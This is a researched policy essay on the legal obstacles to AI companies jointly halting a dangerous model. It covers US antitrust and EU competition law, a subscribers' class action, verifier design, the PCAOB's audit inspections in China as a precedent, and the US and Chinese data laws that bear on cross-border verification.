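Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law had room for cooperation on safety and said that any leading AI company with a concern "would get a meeting", according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' work. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no antitrust exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also thought existing law was sufficient, but her reason was that it already covers dangerous products.

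These remarks leave open the question of a joint halt. Woodward, Kanter and Lehane were all talking about cooperation on safety, such as sharing reports of threats. A joint halt would also require rivals to agree on when to stop selling something, and Kanter thinks AI firms can deliver safe products without coordinating. Congress may not help either. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

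### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result.

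The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' posts as public acceptance of it, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). Musk shared the essay about an hour after it appeared and commented, "Dario is right". Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei that day. The subscribers allege that the coordination began earlier, and cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

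The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They concede little by accepting such requests, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that rivals may lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

The subscribers' hardest task will probably be proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behavior by rivals is not enough on its own. Four executives who say that slowing down is a good idea have not necessarily promised one another to do it. Amodei also asked for legal permission before coordinating, which suggests that he didn't think he had a deal yet. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators looks more like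 an acceptance, but it concerned access for reviewers, not the speed of development. The subscribers would then have to show what they lost by estimating how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged deal.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take the claims against it to private arbitration. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural, and on 19 November Legal 500 still described the main question, whether the companies may agree to slow down, as one for the judge to answer.

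In another California case, a federal judge dismissed ChatGPT users' antitrust claim that Microsoft had harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The facts were quite different, but the result shows that subscribers can struggle to turn a complaint about the AI industry into an antitrust case.

Successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses, and a government investigation can be expensive even for a company that did nothing wrong. According to the French technology site Clubic, an investigation could last years, require millions of pages of documents and lead investigators to take devices from several hundred employees. The material collected could include records that a verifier made during a halt.

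The companies also face a lawsuit for not stopping. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar the four companies and Meta from further developing their most advanced models, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits are suing under California's law against unfair business practices. If they won, the companies would be stopping under a court order, much as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on government orders, and it would be hard to call that an agreement between rivals.

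### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the courts have long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. They use two methods to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without asking what effect they had. Agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or cut output generally fall into this group. The Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes, and executives can go to prison.

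Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in a particular market. The defendants can then show that it also benefited competition, for example by improving a product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefits with less harm. Defendants win most of these cases.

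An agreed halt looks like a cut in output because it leaves customers without a comparable alternative. When one company withdraws a model, its customers can switch to a rival, so the company loses money and has a reason to return with something better. If the four leading companies withdraw their best models together, they can charge the same for weaker models without losing customers to a competitor. An agreed halt is more exposed to antitrust challenge than a slower research schedule because it removes a product that people already pay for.

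Safety is a weaker defence than it might seem. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let defendants argue that competition itself is harmful. In 1990 it also ruled against lawyers in Washington who refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, although higher fees might well have improved representation. Amodei's argument that racing makes AI dangerous is quite close to the engineers'.

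David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, disagrees with this pessimistic reading. According to Clubic, he believes that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Under that doctrine, a restriction can be lawful if it is a secondary part of a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. For example, two companies developing a safety test together might need to agree not to release the models being tested until the test is finished.

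The doctrine works only if the joint project is the main aim and the slowdown follows from it. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the AI companies have limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised common safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight likewise contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Another law firm, Vinson & Elkins, considers the rule of reason a fragile basis for defending a pact to slow innovation. Lawrence's argument seems strongest for a short halt tied to a specific danger and weakest for an open-ended one.

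### One firm halts alone

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that decides by itself to stop serving a model does not violate it. Hiring an auditor to confirm the halt, or asking a cloud provider for its records, creates an ordinary service contract that does not restrain trade. Anything AWS could have signed about Fable 5 in June would have been safe under Section 1.

The risk comes from the company making its rivals an offer, such as "We will keep this model offline as long as our competitors do the same." In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had described on a call with stock analysts how it would raise prices if its only real rival cooperated. The FTC didn't claim that the rival had accepted. It relied on its separate power over unfair methods of competition, which private plaintiffs can't use.

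A company that wants its halt confirmed can mostly avoid this antitrust problem by giving its own reason for stopping, choosing a period that doesn't depend on anyone else, and addressing the attestation to its customers and the public, though rivals can read it too. But a company that promises to stay offline whatever its rivals do gives up the main thing it could have bargained with.

### Rivals agree to halt

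If two companies each sold a model that was good at breaking into computer systems, and agreed to withdraw both models until their safeguards improved, they would be agreeing to sell less. They would have to hope that a judge accepted something like Lawrence's argument.

They would face less antitrust risk if they agreed on a test and each decided separately what to do with a model that failed it. Private safety standards can help buyers, and courts usually judge them under the rule of reason. But companies can also use a standard against a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a meeting with new voters to keep plastic pipes out of a national safety code, and the Supreme Court ruled that it could face antitrust liability. Gomez's complaint about large companies writing the rules would apply to a test that only the biggest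 laboratories could afford to run, because it would keep Cohere's models off the market.

Verification makes an agreed halt look worse in one respect. Companies that agree to restrict sales each have a reason to cheat, because one that keeps selling while the others hold back can take their customers. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that the difficulty of catching cheats undermines most secret price agreements. An independent verifier removes that difficulty, so a prosecutor could point to the verifier's contract as evidence that the companies had a deal and meant to enforce it. If the halt itself was lawful, though, checking it would probably be lawful too, as a reasonable part of the same project.

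### Rivals show each other their usage

Two companies could also check each other directly by exchanging weekly figures for requests, chip-hours and customers. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, and the Supreme Court held in 1978 that courts should judge it by the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Recent, detailed figures about named companies carry the most legal risk, especially in an industry with few sellers. In 1921 the Court ruled against lumber companies that had sent one another detailed reports of their individual sales. Four years later it allowed flooring makers to circulate averages and past sales that did not identify individual customers.

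AI companies' usage figures would be the more problematic kind under all these distinctions. If the invented developer's halted model had used 120,000 chips, a rival that saw the figures would know how much capacity had become free and might guess that a large training run was coming. It would also see which products were growing and whether the developer could take on more customers. If the developer couldn't, the rival could raise its prices with little fear of losing business.

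Publishing only a combined total doesn't hide each company's figure when there are only two companies. If the total is 310,000 chips and one company knows that it used 190,000, it can work out that the other used 120,000. With four companies, each could still work out the combined total for the other three.

US antitrust guidance for health care, which businesses in other industries also followed, used to describe when competitors could exchange information. An exchange was generally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure and none supplied more than a quarter of it. The agencies had withdrawn the guidance by 2023, so even an exchange that met these conditions would now have no guarantee. The four companies in the lawsuit would have failed the test anyway because it required at least five. Data more than three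 months old would also have been useless during the 18-day suspension of Fable 5.

### A common verifier that answers yes or no

A third party can solve most of this problem by sharing only its conclusion, as the auditor in the suggested cloud contract would. Each rival would learn whether the halted model had answered any requests during the agreed period, but nothing about chips, customers or other products. The auditor could share this without delay, because it reveals only whether the company stopped the model as it said it had.

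A verifier could publish only the combined number of requests to all the halted models. Request counts can't be negative, so a total of zero would mean that every company's count was zero. A total above zero would show that at least one company was still serving a halted model but not which one, and the verifier would then have to check each company separately.

But a careful verifier cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful. It keeps the companies from learning too much about each other without settling whether they may agree to stop. The verifier could even become a party to the agreement, through what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The verifier would be the hub, dealing separately with several competitors, the spokes. These separate dealings become one conspiracy if the competitors also have an understanding with one another (the rim) through the hub.

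Competitors can form an agreement under antitrust law without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager in Texas wrote to eight film distributors with demands about ticket prices and showings at competing cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew the others had received the same demands. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had agreed among themselves.

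METR's separate contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI do not amount to an agreement between the two companies, because each gave METR access for its own reasons and neither promised to halt anything in return. A verifier would come much closer to being the hub of a conspiracy if it negotiated the length of a halt between the companies, told each that the others would stop only if it did, or arranged a punishment for whoever restarted first. In American antitrust cases, each member of a conspiracy is liable for the entire damages and cannot make the others pay their share, so one judgment could ruin a small nonprofit.

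The verifier can reduce the risk by using a different team for each company, barring the teams from discussing what they see, and having one person combine their yes-or-no answers. The companies should receive the results through lawyers or safety staff who have no part in pricing or release dates. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors describe similar arrangements, which lawyers call clean teams. METR may find this difficult because it has few staff. Cloud providers might have more people, but they often sell their own models and own shares in a developer, so rivals would worry more about who else saw the data.

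The Justice Department's case against RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords, shows how the department treats a company that collects data from competing firms. The department sued in 2024, accusing RealPage of using landlords' confidential information to help them keep rents high. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, any private data used to train RealPage's software would have to be at least 12 months old, and the company would accept a court-appointed monitor. According to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025), RealPage appeared to avoid significant consequences. RealPage recommended prices to its customers, whereas a halt verifier would send only a yes or a no, which should be much easier to defend.

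### Ways to get permission

Companies that want more certainty before halting together have several options, which differ mainly in whether they block private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

| Route | What the companies would get | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | The department's current intentions about one specific plan | None directly, though a judge may find it persuasive |
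| New guidance like the 2014 cybersecurity statement | A general description of conduct the agencies consider safe | The same |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | Plaintiffs can still sue, but can win less |
| A new statute | Whatever exemption Congress chooses to write | Could block them |

To get a business review letter, companies describe their plan in writing, and the Justice Department says whether it would currently challenge the plan. The department publishes its reply and can later change its position. The process often takes months, but during the 2020 pandemic the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent health-related requests within seven days. A similar promise for AI would make the letters useful for a sudden halt. A plan for a common verifier with separate teams is specific enough for this procedure,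 and Woodward's offer of a meeting suggests that the department would at least read it.

In the 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC explained that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as malware signatures, without raising antitrust concerns. The Justice Department is reportedly considering updated guidance that would cover AI. The article on Mondaq describes the statement as a useful model for sharing vulnerability reports, but warns that it doesn't necessarily settle anything about release dates, output or the pace of development. A confirmation that a model has stopped falls somewhere between these two kinds of information, because it contains no prices or plans but is a fact about output.

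The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, helps companies that do research together. If they notify the government promptly, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Companies could use the Act to develop a verification tool jointly. But its definition of a joint venture leaves out most agreements that restrict members' own separate research, so it would do little to protect a pact to slow down. Holland & Knight calls the Act's protection partial.

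Congress could pass something narrower than a general exemption, as it did in 2015 when it exempted companies that share information about cyber threats but kept the ban on price-fixing. A similar law for halts might protect only the verifier's yes-or-no report and leave open whether the companies were allowed to agree to halt. The Defense Production Act already goes further by covering some agreements themselves. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and the Attorney General has approved, with officials present at the meetings. The government used it for medical supplies in 2020, but using it for a halt would be unusual, because the law is meant to increase supply.

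Informal government approval does not give companies antitrust immunity. Legal 500 notes that President Trump brought the AI companies together for the White House accord of 29 September without giving them any immunity. The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), where oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support prices and argued that federal officials had known about it. The Court said that officials' knowledge, or even tacit approval, conferred no immunity when Congress had specified how to get it.

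### The European Union and the carmakers

European law could also apply to the halt, because the companies sell their models in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and lists limiting technical development as an example. The best precedent is a 2021 decision about diesel cars.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held regular technical meetings about cleaning exhaust with AdBlue, a liquid that breaks down harmful nitrogen oxides. A bigger tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly between refills. Over about five years the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and driving ranges, and assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.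 This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for limiting technical development, without any price fixing.

An AI halt would differ because companies would be agreeing to be more careful rather than less. But under the decision, rivals have to compete on technical progress as well as price, and an agreement to slow down directly limits that progress. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the American Antitrust Division, thinks AI companies that collectively agreed not to adopt safety measures could also be accused of fixing quality. Companies that agree on safeguards should therefore set a minimum and leave each company free to do more, or to keep its model offline for longer.

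The Commission also told the carmakers that they could standardise the opening through which drivers refill the tank and develop a shared software platform for dosing the liquid. By analogy, AI companies could probably agree on a common format for attestations or build a shared tool for counting requests. Agreeing on a date for taking all their models offline would be much riskier.

Article 101 also has an exception that gives safety more room than American law does. An agreement can be lawful if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in the market. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and prove it if someone challenges them. For a joint halt, they would have to explain why separate halts wouldn't have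 worked, and the obvious explanation is that no company wanted to stop alone. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but national courts don't have to follow it.

A verifier in Europe also risks being fined itself. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for makers of plastic additives who were fixing prices, gave them sales data and offered to mediate their disputes. It argued that the cartel rules couldn't apply to it because it sold no additives. In 2015 the EU's highest court disagreed and upheld fines of €348,000. An auditor hired to confirm a halt would be safer not mediating disputes between the companies.

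## American inspection of Chinese audit firms

One country's law may require a verifier that works across borders to open its files while another's forbids it. Accounting firms in China that audited companies listed in New York were in that position for more than a decade. American law required them to let the PCAOB inspect their work, and the Chinese authorities wouldn't allow it. The dispute shows on what terms the United States came to rely on private verifiers based in a rival country.

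The United States accepted audit reports signed in Beijing or Hong Kong, as long as its own officials could check how the auditors had reached their conclusions. A government asked to believe a foreign auditor's report that an AI service has stopped would probably want the same right.

### Two laws in conflict

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. The board has the power to register and inspect auditors, including firms based abroad. Its inspectors mainly read an auditor's working papers, the file of evidence that includes letters from banks, contracts and notes of the tests the auditor ran.

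Article 177 of China's Securities Law, in force in its present form since March 2020, bars foreign securities regulators from investigating or collecting evidence directly on Chinese territory. It also bars any organisation or individual from providing documents about securities business to recipients abroad without the consent of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and other relevant government departments. Chinese officials had already refused access for years under older rules on state secrets and on the records of companies listed abroad.

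The same article lets the CSRC arrange joint supervision with foreign regulators. Officials in Beijing could therefore give American inspectors access to the files at any time without changing the law, but the audit firms could not.

In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for refusing to hand over working papers. An SEC judge ordered a six-month ban in 2014, but it never took effect because the firms settled the next year for $500,000 each. A cloud provider or auditor in China that is asked to verify that an AI service has stopped could face the same choice between disclosing evidence and obeying Chinese law, since other Chinese laws restrict disclosure of data abroad. The developer's consent would not be enough, although it removes most of the obstacles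 in American law.

### The Luckin Coffee fraud

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain, listed on the Nasdaq exchange in May 2019. In January 2020 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, published an anonymous report on Luckin. The investigators said they had recorded more than 11,000 hours of video in Luckin's shops and collected more than 25,000 receipts. Order numbers on the receipts skipped ahead during the day, which made the shops look busier than they were. In April Luckin disclosed that employees had fabricated about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) of sales. Seven weeks later the Senate unanimously passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act.

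The Luckin case only partly supported the argument for inspections. People who had been counting the company's customers raised the alarm first. Its auditor, the Chinese affiliate of Ernst & Young, then found fake transactions while checking the 2019 accounts. The PCAOB would have reviewed that audit only after it was finished.

Sending requests to a halted AI service is a similar check, but it is less likely to catch cheating. Luckin claimed sales it had never made, so a count that came out too low was enough to expose it, whereas a company cheating on a halt would be hiding use that did happen.

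### A penalty the companies feared

President Trump signed the Act in December 2020. If the PCAOB found for three consecutive years that a foreign government was preventing complete inspections, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that relied on the uninspected auditors. A company could end its first ban by certifying that it would use an auditor the PCAOB could inspect, but a second ban would last at least five years.

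The law firm Winston & Strawn dates the PCAOB's first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong to December 2021. About 200 China-based companies faced delisting, according to the *National Law Review*. Mayer Brown's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022) puts the value of the threatened securities at about $1.5 trillion.

None of these companies could order the CSRC to open the files. But they and their shareholders, who included the Chinese state, had a lot to lose, so they had good reason to press Beijing for a deal. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said that access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had an interest in pleasing Congress, but the timing supports her claim. The CSRC began handing over documents for American investigations in April 2022, four months after the first finding.

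Two weeks before the two sides reached an agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would instead withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. Companies with the most sensitive records may be the most willing to give up a benefit that the other country can take away, such as a stock listing.

For a halt, that benefit would have to be something the developer needs and can't easily get elsewhere. Access to American chips and cloud services might work for a Chinese developer that depends on them, but not for one that runs on Huawei's hardware. Beijing has even less leverage over Anthropic, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

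The threat of a ban also depends on Chinese companies wanting American listings. UDN's *陸企赴美上市 降到冰點*, a Taiwanese news report, says that only three Chinese companies had listed on the two main American exchanges so far in 2026, the fewest in 20 years. It attributes this to tighter Chinese approvals and higher American listing requirements. Companies already in New York still have listings to lose, but a ban means little to a company that was never going to list there.

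### The agreement of August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists three conditions:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its staff can see complete working papers and keep what they need.
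- They can interview and take testimony from anyone who worked on those audits.

The two sides did not publish the agreement, as the law firm Davis Polk noted, and each released its own summary. According to the CSRC's summary for Chinese readers, the two sides would discuss inspection plans in advance, documents would pass through Chinese regulators, and Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Both accounts can be true, since an inspector can choose a file without asking anyone and then receive it from a Chinese official who sits in on the interviews. Leaving room for both accounts probably made the deal easier to sign. A company deciding whether to keep its own model offline under a similar agreement would want to read the terms.

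Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said that under the agreement the PCAOB had accepted "view only" procedures for a narrow class of information, such as personal details. Inspectors could read this information in full but not take it away. China let other audit records leave the mainland for inspection for the first time, according to the South China Morning Post.

A similar procedure would suit an AI service's usage records. A foreign verifier could read request logs on the developer's premises, with customers' names visible, and take away only the totals.

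Model weights are much more sensitive than a passport number, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Neither a developer nor its government would rely on a view-only promise to protect them. The verifier could instead watch the developer compute file fingerprints on the developer's own machines, much as in the suggested cloud contract. Asking to confirm that the developer had deleted the weights would go far beyond any request the PCAOB made.

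### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB tested the agreement before declaring that it worked. According to its second *FACT SHEET* (2022) on China, from December, more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and sought out the kinds of audit that China had refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies.

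The inspectors began with five audits. They then added two in which the firms had done part of the work for another auditor, and an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day. They requested documents halfway through and again at the end, and both batches arrived on time. According to the PCAOB, the Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing.

A verifier checking that an AI service has stopped could copy much of this. It could first ask to see whatever the developer had been most reluctant to show, such as government customers' accounts or a data centre abroad, and keep the right to make further requests as it learned more.

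The timing of these inspections would be harder to copy for AI services. After the two sides signed their agreement, the PCAOB told the firms which audits it had chosen, so the firms had some warning. This did little harm, because American rules required auditors to complete their files within 45 days of issuing a report and to document any later additions. But an AI developer with two weeks' warning could switch off a hidden service and restart it after the inspectors left. The verifier would therefore have to arrive unannounced or work from records that the developer couldn't alter.

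### What the inspectors found

In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its conclusions, though the company's accounts may still be correct. Williams called the rates unacceptable but said they were consistent with other first inspections around the world.

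An auditor checking a halt could easily repeat some of KPMG's errors. According to the PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP* (2023), the firm tested how two companies controlled changes to their computer systems by sampling from a list of changes, without checking that the list was complete. At one of those companies it also tested whether people lost access to the systems promptly, without finding out when they were supposed to lose it. An auditor who made both mistakes during a halt could approve a list of endpoints with one missing and fail to notice that some customers had kept access for an extra week. KPMG Huazhen belongs to one of the world's four largest accounting networks, so an attestation from a well-known firm doesn't guarantee that the auditor tested for completeness.

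The PCAOB reviewed parts of four of the 107 audits in which the firm had a role, and cautioned that they weren't necessarily a representative sample. Its inspectors had no direct access to the audited companies and could see only what the auditor had kept and what the companies had published. American officials who read a Chinese auditor's file on a halt would likewise have no direct access to the machines. They could judge whether the auditor had looked carefully, but if it had kept poor records, they couldn't reconstruct what had been running.

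People can also easily mistake access for good results. Williams warned in December 2022 that the finding of complete access was not a "clean bill of health" for the audit firms, as Malay Mail (2022) reported. If a government announced that it had full access to a rival's verifier, many people would take that to mean the model was off.

The inspections were also slow. The KPMG report mostly concerned accounts for 2021 and came out more than 16 months after that year ended. The fieldwork alone took three and a half times as long as the suspension of Fable 5. Such delays are tolerable for accounts, because working papers describe past events that the company can no longer change. A halt has to hold from day to day, so a foreign verifier would need staff or instruments in place throughout.

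### A finding the regulator can reverse

On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was obstructing inspections. This reset the three-year countdown to delisting, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022), and Congress soon shortened the period to two years. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* says companies could still be delisted later, because the PCAOB would decide again every year. The PCAOB can also act between annual decisions if China obstructs it.

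The PCAOB's finding concerns access, and this may be the feature most worth copying. The PCAOB has to show that officials withheld a file or that a witness did not appear, which its staff would know immediately, without proving that any Chinese company lied. It may be impossible to prove that a hidden copy of a model is running, but a verifier can easily record that a developer turned it away. That refusal could then release a rival from its own promise, as the dismissal of an embedded evaluator might.

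That response would be much faster than a trading ban, which now takes two years of obstruction, but it would also be easier to abuse. A company that wanted to restart its own model could demand unreasonable access and then complain when it was refused. The PCAOB made such disputes less likely by setting out its criteria before it judged China's compliance and by using the same inspection methods as in other countries.

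China accepted an American body as the judge. According to the CSRC, the agreement also lets each side inspect relevant firms in the other's territory, but hardly any American companies list in mainland China, so Beijing has had little reason to use the right. A mutual halt would require real inspections in both directions, so Washington would have to let a verifier that Beijing trusted examine the records of an American developer, and perhaps those of Amazon or Google. The audit dispute provides no evidence that Washington would allow this.

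### From Hong Kong to Shanghai

The access has lasted, at least formally. In 2023 the PCAOB expected its inspections to reach firms with 99% of the market for Chinese and Hong Kong firms' audits of US-listed companies, up from 40% in the first year. In October 2026 its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched its inspectors work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB, and that the American side insisted it had not lowered its standards.

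American officials are less sure that the access is complete. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into the quality of access in China, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026), which also describes suspicions that China may be "gaming" the agreement. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) also notes the growing American scrutiny. The PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* mentions no new finding against China between early September and 19 November. China has issued rules this year against cooperating with "improper" foreign laws, according to The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms*. If China applied these rules to audit firms, the old conflict could return.

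Firms that the PCAOB does not inspect can also do some of the work. In December 2025 the PCAOB punished a registered American audit firm for, among other things, failing to supervise an unregistered accounting firm based in China, according to its *All Auditor Updates*. A foreign verifier checking a halt might also hire local contractors to visit data centres or read logs in Chinese. The agreement would have to require the verifier to name these contractors and give inspectors the same access to their files as to its own.

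## Proposals for checking a halt between the United States and China

Suppose an American developer and a Chinese one each sell a model that is good at breaking into computer systems, and each agrees to stop serving it as long as the other stops too. Both would want proof, but nearly every verifier in the earlier cases answers to one of the two governments. Amazon, Nvidia and METR are American, and Huawei is Chinese. Chinese audit firms could open their files to American inspectors only after the Chinese government allowed it.

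The two developers would also have to choose models whose weights are still private. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. A developer that has done so can end its own service but can't stop others from running the model.

### What Washington can order

American law can require a cloud provider to disclose data, keep the disclosure secret, or cut off a customer. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider that receives a valid American warrant, subpoena or court order must hand over the requested data it controls, wherever that data is stored. A Chinese developer that let an American cloud provider check its halt would therefore have to assume that American investigators could obtain the evidence, even if the provider kept it in Singapore.

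A court can also forbid the provider to tell anyone about the demand. Such an order normally requires silence but doesn't require the provider to lie, which is a good reason to issue attestations regularly. If a provider signs one every month and then stops, readers will know something has changed even if the provider can't explain. Online services have used this device, known as a warrant canary, for years, but American courts haven't settled whether the government could make a company keep signing.

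The US government might want silence because one of its own agencies was still using the model. In June it publicly let some American organisations return to Mythos 5, and it could make a similar arrangement in secret.

The order against Fable 5 covered all foreign nationals, so a Chinese inspector who tested the model by sending it requests would have lost access. American export rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. An inspector might therefore need a licence to look at some chip designs or software, though probably not to receive a count of requests.

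China has no comparable way to get records from American clouds. The CLOUD Act lets the United States sign agreements that allow other governments to send orders directly to American providers, and Britain and Australia have such agreements. The Attorney General must first certify that the other country's law protects privacy and civil liberties, which makes an agreement with China very unlikely.

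### What Beijing can order

An American provider can usually release its usage records to anyone if the customer consents. A Chinese provider may need the state's consent as well. Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement authority without official approval. The fine for doing so can reach 5 million yuan, or roughly $700,000, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). A large cloud company could afford that, but the authorities can also suspend its business or revoke its licence.

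China's Data Security Law does not define a transfer to a foreign authority or explain how to apply for approval, according to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021). A private auditor is neither a court nor a police force, so Article 36 of the law may not stop a Chinese cloud provider from showing it usage records. The article might apply if the auditor planned to pass its findings to the US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. Records that Huawei's cloud keeps in Singapore or Brazil seem to fall outside the article, because it covers data stored in China.

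China's laws on secrets are broader. The Counter-Espionage Law, as amended in 2023, protects documents and data that concern national security and interests, even if they are not classified as state secrets. Private fact-finding can be risky even without a spying charge. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five local employees. The authorities accused the firm of operating illegally and later fined it for conducting statistical investigations without approval. An auditor counting a Chinese developer's chips and customers would be doing similar work.

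A Chinese verifier could also pass information to its own government. Article 35 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021; English text in China Daily) requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data to protect national security, subject to strict approval procedures. An American developer would worry that those bodies could obtain anything a Chinese auditor learned in the developer's data centres.

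The two governments could remove many of these obstacles by agreement. Article 36 requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests in line with the treaties and agreements China has joined, so a treaty could give the approval in advance. Jones Day reads the article as suggesting that the authorities would also consider how the other country had treated China's requests. On that reading, Beijing would have a legal reason to insist that its inspectors get the same access in Virginia that American inspectors get in Shanghai.

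### Who does the checking in the treaty proposals

Researchers who design AI treaties tend to assume that governments will use their power over companies to cheat. Baker and colleagues consider a case in which a government organises collusion among its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and developers. In that case, a verifier couldn't rely on one company to check another, and an AWS billing record would be no better evidence than Anthropic's own log.

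They still give companies some work. Developers and clouds would declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. A cloud would also have to report violations by its customers. It should notice them sooner than a foreign verifier could, so a failure to report might suggest that it was involved. The verifier, which could be a government body or a third party, would check the declarations in up to six ways:

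- security features built into the chips
- devices that copy the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each verification method could in principle confirm compliance on its own. Using several makes cheating riskier, because a state would need engineers to sabotage the sensors, and any of those engineers might reveal it.

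One rule that Baker and colleagues discuss is a halt, under which nobody deploys a model on a large scale while it poses unmanageable security risks. They are less confident about detecting a small service for a few customers. Only the first two methods might catch one, because they reveal what the chips are processing. Sensors have too wide a margin of error, and a small service needs too few people for a leak to be likely. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google 1,254 to its Gemini models, but a handful of engineers could keep an existing model running.

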